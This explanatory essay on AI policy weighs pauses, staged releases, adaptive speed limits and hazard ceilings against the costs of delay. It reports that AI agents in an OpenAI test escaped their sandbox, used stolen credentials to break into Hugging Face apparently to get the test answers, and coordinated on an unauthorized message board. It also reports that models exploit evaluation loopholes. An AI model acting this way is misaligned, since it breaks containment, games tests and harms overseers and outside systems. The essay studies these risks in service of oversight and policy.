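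*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's work, says that misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment. A pause therefore makes sense only if people can learn about such harms during it or are already very worried about them. There is also some evidence that laboratory testing is getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

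In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments that could expose harms while the damage can still be limited, and reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. The advice to experiment is sensible, but his model favors small experiments only if they reveal more than their size would suggest. In the two-period example, if a fifth of full deployment has only a one-in-five chance of exposing a harm, starting with a fifth is worth about 3.4, compared with 4 for deploying fully at once. The smaller trial needs at least a one-in-three chance of exposing a real harm to be better than deploying fully at once.

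In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the chance that a trial reveals the risks as (*n*/κ)^α, where *n* is the number of people in the trial, κ is the number that would make learning certain, and α is between 0 and 1. If κ is the whole population, a trial on 1% of people has a 10% chance of revealing the risks when α is 0.5, and a 63% chance when α is 0.1. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of α for AI, and it presumably varies with the harm. A trial with a few thousand users may be enough to show that a model gives dangerous medical advice, but it can't show what happens to an election when everyone uses the model. Small experiments have much the same weakness that Gans sees in laboratories, which he says can find only the direct effects of AI and not the effects of everyone adjusting to it.

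Guerreiro and colleagues propose that when the risks are uncertain enough, the regulator should require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to approve the product or withdraw it. They recall that people often found this idea implausible when they first presented their paper, but they treat Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real case of such a trial. However, they find that developers left to themselves test on too many people and then release some products that society would be better off without. Their policy relies on being able to withdraw a product after the trial.

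A company that buys AI also has its own reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. By running a pilot, the firm can learn how to use AI without committing to the full cost. This incentive may slow adoption without any government rule. But the firm learns mostly how AI affects its own business, and much less about how it affects anyone else.

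Some harms also take time to appear, however widely AI is deployed. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has reached a large scale and enough time has passed. If AI tutors take ten years to damage children's writing, putting them in every school this year will probably not reveal the damage much sooner, and it will harm many more children. Gans's case for acceleration is strongest when harms appear soon after people start using AI and the company can still withdraw the product.

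### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm chooses the scale of a technology, ℓₜ, in each period *t* and can never reduce it. Scale can mean development or deployment, so the argument could support limits on training as well as on release or adoption. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and gives less weight to harm, relative to gains, than society does. The regulator doesn't know how large either difference is.

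An adaptive speed limit is a series of caps, L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ L₃ and so on. The regulator sets each one using what it has learned so far, both from the technology's scale and from the passage of time. The penalty in each period, φₜ, is

φₜ = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ Lₜ, and φₜ = +∞ if ℓₜ > Lₜ

The firm can thus expand freely up to the cap but never beyond it. To find the caps, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the firm itself, knowing only what it knows. That path maximizes

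E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, ℓₜ)]

where E is the expected value, β discounts the future, θ is 1 if the technology is good and 0 if it is bad, and *v* is society's gain or loss in each period. Let W be the highest value the regulator can reach.

If revealing whether AI is safe takes a fifth of full deployment in the two-period example, W is 7.2. The cap in the first period is a fifth of full deployment. In the second period, the cap rises to full deployment if AI proves safe and stays at a fifth if it doesn't. If time alone reveals whether AI is safe, the first cap is zero, so the speed limit begins as a pause.

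Theorem 1 is that the adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible guarantee. If F is what the firm learns and U is its preferences, then

min over F and U of E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, ℓₜ)] = W

under the speed limit, and no other rule can make this minimum higher than W.

No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself. Society also never gets less. The firm can't exceed the caps, so the only danger is that it stays below them. But the firm is keener to expand than society is, and at least as well informed. If it still holds back, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something soon that makes waiting worthwhile, and in either case society gains from the delay too.

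Suppose the firm in the two-period example secretly finds out at the start whether AI is safe. If AI is harmful, the firm doesn't deploy it, because it would bear some of the loss. If AI is safe, the firm deploys a fifth in the first period and everything in the second. Society gets 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 on average, which is better than the guaranteed 7.2. The regulator still can't let the firm exceed the cap whenever it says that AI is safe, because a reckless firm would say so too. The regulator can't sell permission to exceed the cap either, because a reckless firm that is keen enough to deploy would pay any finite price.

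Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will still want to enforce the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't replace the rest of the rule with something that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. If the number of possible scales is finite, a rule both guarantees W and is time-consistent only if it is the adaptive speed limit, φ*, apart from payments that don't affect anyone's choices.

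Other rules can guarantee W, but they need the same caps, so they can differ from a speed limit only by attaching payments to what the firm does below those caps. Suppose the regulator in the example offers the firm 5 for deploying the full fifth. A firm that knows AI is harmful will deploy it anyway, because its own share of the harm over two periods is only 4. Society's average falls from 9.6 to 7.2. The guarantee still holds, but the regulator would do better to cancel the payment and use a speed limit, which has the same caps without payments.

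A government therefore doesn't have to bind itself in advance, which is useful when its successor can repeal the law. But the theorem assumes the regulator's goals stay the same. A new government that cared more about growth and less about harm would want higher caps.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that more of a technology is either always better or always worse. But AI is likely to be good in some uses and bad in others, and the best amount may be somewhere in the middle. For instance, a technology that is good when adopted slowly can be bad when adopted fast enough to overload the retraining queue.

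They also assume that whatever is bad for society is at least somewhat bad for the firm. A social media platform that profits from disinformation doesn't fit this assumption. It might hold back a safe product because the product earns too little, and deploy a harmful one right up to the cap, so holding back would not be a sign of danger. A speed limit would still stop the platform from exceeding the cap, but it would no longer guarantee society at least W.

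Whether a company can undo a wide deployment depends on how it releases the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts closed models with open-weight ones on this point. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it if outside evaluators find a problem, such as a tendency to flatter users or encourage self-harm. But anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy, so OpenAI can't take back gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. This is a good argument for being stricter about releasing open weights than about giving access to a closed model.

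Withdrawing a product doesn't always undo the harm. Governments banned leaded gasoline and the chlorofluorocarbons used in refrigerators only after lead had poisoned people and the chlorofluorocarbons had damaged the ozone layer. Adoption can also be hard to reverse, even if the model is closed. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools, even if they turn out to harm learning.

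To enforce a speed limit, the regulator must also know how far the technology has spread. The regulator could ask the developer of a closed model how many customers use it and for what. Nobody can monitor open-weight models this way, and the number of downloads doesn't show how many copies are running or what people do with them. Open-weight releases are therefore the hardest to measure as well as the hardest to reverse. The regulator must also decide what to measure, since counting customers would miss the developer's own use of its models.

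The most demanding assumption is that the regulator can work out the best path. The speed limit protects society against a firm whose knowledge and motives are uncertain, but not against a regulator that misjudges the odds or the size of the harm. If the chance of harm in the two-period example were 1% instead of 20%, deploying fully at once would be worth 19.2, and starting with a fifth only about 11.8. A regulator that still assumed 20% would lose most of the first period's benefit for very little protection.

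Bengio and colleagues call the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Adjusting the caps as evidence arrives helps, but the regulator still has to set the first cap before it has learned much.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the caps should be, and they leave open whether AI needs any limit yet. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause now looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. The absence of harm is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, since in the two-period example, deploying fully at once also turns out well 80% of the time. What people learned is a better reason to think a pause in 2023 would have been too early.

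## The argument from safeguards that lag behind capability

A company can finish a more capable model in a few months, but people may need longer to learn how to control it, or to fix software that criminals could attack with it. Supporters of this argument want AI to become more capable no faster than people can build such safeguards.

Limiting a model's release can give defenders time to put safeguards against misuse in place. Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, gave defenders a head start on patching security flaws. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, have since warned that the world has only a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread AI cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

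Other safeguards, such as alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring (noticing when it doesn't), protect against loss of control. They have to work before release, because a model can do damage while its developers are still testing it. Most proposals based on this argument would therefore limit training or developers' internal use of models.

Such limits delay release indirectly. If a government makes a company start training six months later, customers will get the model about six months later too. A limit on using a model inside the laboratory delays only later models. Neither rule slows the adoption of models already on sale.

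Some people building AI say safeguards already lag behind its capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research prototype. AI agents running on these models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to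 the test.

At first the attack seemed to involve one or two agents. An independent review by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found in late August that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

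Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But the test environment failed to contain the agents, OpenAI didn't notice in time, and the public didn't learn the scale of the attack until more than a month later. OpenAI shut down the prototype and paused parts of its frontier development.

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), Hugging Face also used AI, an open-weight Chinese model, to help it respond. It counted some 17,600 actions by the intruders, too many for people to piece together by hand. Slowing AI may therefore also slow some of the safeguards.

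### The July statement

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, including 533 from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the signatories, 267 withheld their names. Named signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

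The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the US government to back international work on the tools, both technical and institutional, that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research. It neither asks any company to slow down now nor proposes a speed. Any resulting limit would apply to development inside the companies, and the statement makes no request about adoption.

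Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the statement, compared it to preparing for a storm when the forecast gives a 50% chance of one. Governments could hardly negotiate and test a way of verifying a slowdown in the middle of an emergency, so they have good reason to build the tools early, but not yet to use them.

The signatories agree on little beyond that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response. The number of signatures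 is therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but it gives little support to any particular limit.

### Amodei's September essay

In September 2026, Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that, by his account, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second reason is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at the 6-to-12-month estimate, so it is best to treat it as an informed guess.

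His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
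3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the agreements on rates would directly slow anything down. The evaluators would make it possible to tell whether companies kept to them. Training would continue under the plan, and companies would spend more time aligning their models and building safeguards.

Amodei argues that the value of any slowdown depends on what people would do with the extra time. He thinks they would have done very little with it in 2023, because studying the dangers of AI on the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

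In a letter published in September, the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with independent verification, because AI is likely to move faster than governments. It asks them to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. The case for slowing down depends on how much a month of research improves safety, but neither the letter nor Amodei's essay gives a way to measure this.

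### When extra time reduces the risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out the consequences of different answers. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan divides this hazard into two parts.

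State hazard is the risk of running a model of a given capability. It accumulates over time, because each month of operation gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the steps from today's models to some much stronger one add 0.10 in total. If development takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.28), or 24%. If development takes 30 months and nobody learns anything useful in the meantime, the cumulative hazard is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and the probability rises to 33%. The slower pace adds 12 months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

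If safety research halves both hazards throughout those 30 months, the probability falls to 18%. The research has to cut them by 30% to offset the longer exposure, so a slowdown is worthwhile only if it produces at least that much protection.

In Gan's main scenario, however, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later moves faster through the levels of capability where state hazard is high. This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, a fast catch-up after a pause could make catastrophe more likely.

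### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan models the period between an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. A laboratory starts with half its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The hazard at any moment is

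λ = (*h* + *k* × *f*) × e^(−S)

*h* is state hazard per month, *k* is step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *f* is how fast capability is growing. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

A regulator has to commit to two limits before knowing how productive safety research is. The first is a ceiling on the hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The second is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could catch up if the delay were longer.

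Without any protection, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all of the laboratory's compute in safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. Research has diminishing returns, so 20 times the usual share of compute makes it only 2.7 times as fast. The halvings take at least 17.2 months in total, before rounding, and the regulator has 30 months: the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 more that the deadline allows.

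Both promises can therefore be kept in theory. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both. The real threshold is higher than 57%, because that figure leaves no compute for developing anything.

Gan's solution is for the laboratory to stop improving capability for 12 months and put all its compute into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety. The laboratory can keep both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed.

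At that level of productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in Gan's main scenario at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

The 13% loss over five years is small because compute and models keep improving, so most of the value comes later, but customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. Gan's measure also leaves out the harm of cutting off hospitals and firms that already depend on AI. A company would struggle to survive 30 months without customers, and a government would find it hard to defend the rule that caused this.

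Cheaper versions work only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. In the table, Gan's assumed productivity is 1.

| | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Probability of catastrophe at a productivity of 1 | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
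| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. A company could comply by staying at the ceiling for all 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would then be about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Risk is low under Gan's policies because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator concerned with the total risk would do better to cap the cumulative hazard.

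### Where the numbers come from

Gan says that his inputs are judgments, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the productivity of safety research comes indirectly from the same example. The forecasters judged that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to get the same result. The figure of 2.9 months per halving is therefore the forecasters' guess in different units, and nobody has observed safety research halving a hazard.

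The learn-first policy also relies on knowledge gained from today's models still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, more than Gan assumes, and the promises fail. Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 for much the same reason, as he thought lessons from weak models wouldn't carry over.

This affects when to pause. In the main scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development, and a 12-month pause works best at the very start. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is a little after month 9. But waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Starting very late is much worse, because the current model is already dangerous by then and little development remains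 that new knowledge could make safer.

The loss of services to customers also depends on how long development takes. If it takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the policy that puts all spare compute into safety reduces customer services over five years by 43%.

Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys, that assessors can see the hazard, and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which is hard in practice. He also assumes that state hazard depends on how capable the best AI system is, not on how many copies are running or what they can reach. A government that kept a dangerous system off the internet, or out of power stations, would presumably lower state hazard without waiting for any research. Gan's model therefore leaves out one of the main ways that limits on release and adoption could reduce the hazard.

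A company might not need to slow capability research at all. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a policy that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without changing when any capability is reached. The policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts smaller. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services. For the same loss of services, the best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The learn-first policy reduces the risk further, but customers give up far more, so a government has to decide how much risk it is willing to leave.

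### Those who want a halt

Some critics think pacing is far too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants companies to stop developing superintelligence, called the July statement decent by the standards of 2024 but a long way from real candor. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune it would be insane to leave AI in full control of improving itself unless it was clearly aligned.

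Their disagreement with Amodei is largely about how productive safety research is. If it is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the 5.8 halvings take almost six years, and if it is a tenth as productive, they take more than 14. An extra year or two would then accomplish little. Gan also finds that when research is a quarter as productive, a company that slows just enough to stay under the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with going at full speed, because it spends years operating dangerous models. Someone who expects research to be this slow has good reason to want development to stop before those models exist.

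Critics also doubt that careful companies will succeed. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk isn't fixed and depends on how people build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection is fair, because people might be able to influence the risk without being able to make it low enough.

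A halt is also risky, because state hazard continues while it lasts. In Gan's scenario, ten years at the level of the Automated Coder, with no progress on safety, would carry a 25% probability of catastrophe. Halting earlier, with weaker models, would be safer. But if Amodei is right that researchers learn little about strong models from weak ones, they would also learn less during an early halt, and it might have to last for decades. The choice between pacing and halting depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models that are still safe to run.

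### Those who doubt the danger

Other critics think there is little to slow down for. In June 2026, after Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't see the cause for concern. He thought the growing share of code written by AI showed that the technology was helpful, not that it had made a great leap. He also doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before.

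Anthropic's motives are a reason to check its evidence, but they don't show that the evidence is wrong. Giansiracusa also spoke a month before the Hugging Face incident in July. The incident makes it hard to argue that loss of control is only a marketing story, although it was far less severe than the catastrophe in Gan's model.

A narrower objection draws on *The Goodhart Singularity*, in which Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but rejects the usual inference that an AI far better than people at everything would soon follow. If he is right, the most dangerous models are further away, and there is more time to build safeguards without limiting deployment.

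Many estimates of the danger are well below 75%. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave similarly extreme outcomes a 5% to 10% chance. With a 25% risk at full speed and the same ceiling, his formula requires about 3.6 halvings over 10.5 months, instead of 5.8 over 17.2 months.

With a 5% risk, the hazard in his scenario would stay below the ceiling even at full speed, so the company wouldn't have to slow down. A hazard ceiling would therefore slow deployment little if the doubters are right, whereas a fixed delay would slow it by the same amount whoever is right. But the assessors would have to know whether the risk was 5% or 75%, and at present they would be deciding largely on judgment.

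## The objection that delay costs more than it saves

A limit that holds back dangerous uses of AI will usually hold back some good ones too. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is some 62 million a year, so if AI could eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. Such losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an undiscovered drug would have saved.

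Opponents of a limit think governments give these losses too little weight. They also argue that firms have to use AI to learn what it is good for, that no central office can know the right speed, and that existing law can deal with harms as they appear.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, is probably the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try out a new technology unless somebody can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Licensing requires a developer to show that a model is safe enough to release, whereas Thierer would put the burden of proof on the government. In a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he gives professional institutions and nongovernmental bodies an essential role in setting norms for AI and pointing out its risks.

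The principle allows a limit when there is a compelling case of serious harm, so much of the disagreement is about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

Supporters of this view also expect people to learn by using AI. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee in November 2025 that new technologies spread slowly because firms have to reorganize around them. American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but it didn't overtake steam until around 1920, and the switch took another 20 years to finish. Owners had perfected their layouts for steam and had to experiment to learn what electric motors could do. If a government postpones AI adoption, this learning starts later, and perhaps harms are also discovered later, as Gans argues.

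The studies that Rinehart (2025) reviews in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* partly support his argument. When a company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant, they resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about 34%, and experienced ones hardly at all. That would have been hard to predict without trying it. In a trial with 16 experienced software developers, however, AI tools made the work take 19% longer, yet the developers believed afterwards that the tools had saved them 20% of their time. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the trial still shows that people can use a technology and draw the wrong conclusion about it.

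This argument counts mainly against limits on release and adoption, because a limit on training still lets firms experiment with the models already on sale.

### What a central office can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner can collect it. An official in the capital doesn't know, as a hospital manager does, whether the nurses have time to check an AI's notes. The council proposed in India's Economic Survey would need this kind of knowledge about thousands of workplaces.

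The online essay *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* applies similar reasoning to AI development. It describes the choice as "market vs committee" and accepts that going fast isn't safe, but argues that the alternative is worse, partly because a pause is unlikely to last and would create destructive incentives.

Hayek's argument depends on prices, from which each firm learns what others want and what things cost. OpenAI can't learn from any price what its agents might do to another company's servers. Competing AI companies therefore learn a great deal about what customers will pay for, and much less about harm to everyone else. The knowledge needed to limit training is also less scattered, because a handful of companies hold most of it and outside evaluators could examine it. The knowledge problem is a strong reason not to let officials decide which firms may automate which jobs, but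 a weaker reason not to limit the development of frontier models.

### Relying on existing law

Rinehart cites Thierer's point that many US rules already apply to AI. Consumer protection law, product recalls, lawsuits for damages and insurance give companies reasons to be careful. Rinehart wants Congress to clarify these laws and extend them where necessary, stop states from passing conflicting ones, and set up pilot programs in which firms can test AI.

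Rinehart warns that new rules cost more than their sponsors expect. Colorado's officials first said that the state could carry out its 2024 AI law within existing budgets, but the state's budget director later put the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year. Rinehart also asked language models to estimate the work of complying with New York's RAISE Act, and their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. That is at most the work of one or two employees, which a frontier company can easily afford. These figures are evidence against a patchwork of state laws, but they are little evidence against a national rate limit, whose main drawback would be delaying AI's benefits.

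Lawsuits work best when the victim, the culprit and the damage are all clear, as they largely were when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They work badly if the harm takes ten years to appear or is larger than the company can pay for, and a court can't undo permanent harm. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, says the related view that market forces will encourage safety has some merit, but adds that delaying action has its own risks.

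### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for doubting that AI needs a limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in their sense can still transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions change. If they are right, society will get much of the time it needs without a government-imposed delay.

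In their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a writer who thinks that cyber and biological risks justify restricting what companies may release. They would rather make society resilient enough to withstand attacks whichever models are available. But resilience takes time to build, and a staged release like that of Claude Mythos Preview can provide some of that time.

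In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan acknowledge that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But they object to people who treat the status quo as the goal, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July that the normal-technology view holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, as he recounts in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). In September he called a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". One of the most prominent skeptics of rapid AI-driven change thus accepts that governments may need to regulate how AI is used inside the laboratory.

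### How fast adoption is

Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, and that in some countries more than half the population uses it. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share is probably still below 10%. People already use AI in health care, education and scientific research, but at very uneven rates around the world.

Firms are adopting AI more slowly. Rinehart cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of US businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.9% in September 2025. By then it had reached 29.9% in the information sector, but only 3.0% in construction and 2.9% in hotels and restaurants. The Census Bureau later began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and 19.8% of businesses said yes in April 2026, though part of that jump comes from the new wording.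 Adoption was already accelerating under the old wording, rising 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and 4.0 points in the following year.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, searched the annual reports of large American companies for signs of deeper change. In 2025, 11% of the firms had built AI deeply into their business and another 10% were using it in production. The two groups together made up 5% in 2022. Technology companies account for about two thirds of the deep integration. The study found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. Annual reports may leave out much of what a company does with AI, but they are probably better evidence than executives' speeches.

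AI researchers have expected a long gap between what AI can do and what it does in the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The second date doesn't deserve much weight, because a year earlier it had been 2164.

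If adoption stays this slow, a cap on it may be unnecessary, though a cap set above the actual speed would do little harm beyond adding paperwork. Delaying new models can still delay their benefits, even when adoption is slow. If every new drug spends eight years in trials, a drug that AI finds a year later reaches patients a year later, and the same is true for trials of any length. The only exception is when hospitals can run a limited number of trials and promising drugs are already waiting, because a drug found a year earlier might have spent that year in the queue.

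Many firms may be in a similar position with AI, since most could spend years learning to use the models already on sale. These firms would lose relatively little from a limit on training. The losses would be larger where current models aren't yet good enough for the job.

### Whether AI can remove its own barriers

Some AI executives expect capable models to remove such barriers. Kapoor and colleagues cite the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. One plausible mechanism is that an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, can connect itself to a company's old software, rewrite the procedures and train the staff.

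Software companies are a good test because they face few physical or legal obstacles. Narayanan says that many now have AI write essentially all their code and release software moderately faster, but that it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and hand over. This is fairly strong evidence that automating a task doesn't automate the whole business, but it covers only about a year, and electrification took decades.

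Some barriers will be harder to remove. AI can help design a clinical trial, but measuring how patients are doing after five years still takes five years. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to speed up drug testing, including tests run on computers. Regulators would have to decide when to accept results from those tests.

If AI does remove the barriers to its own adoption, a delay will mean losing more benefits, because they would otherwise have come sooner. But job losses and other harms would come sooner too, leaving governments less time to respond. The executives' prediction therefore isn't enough to decide whether to have a limit, although it makes it riskier to wait for adoption statistics before preparing one.

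### Evidence from drug approval

Drug regulators have been trading speed against safety for decades. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries, without better evidence that it was safe. Thalidomide turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the US.

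Waiting also does harm. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and reach decisions sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, so the gain was at least two and a half times the loss.

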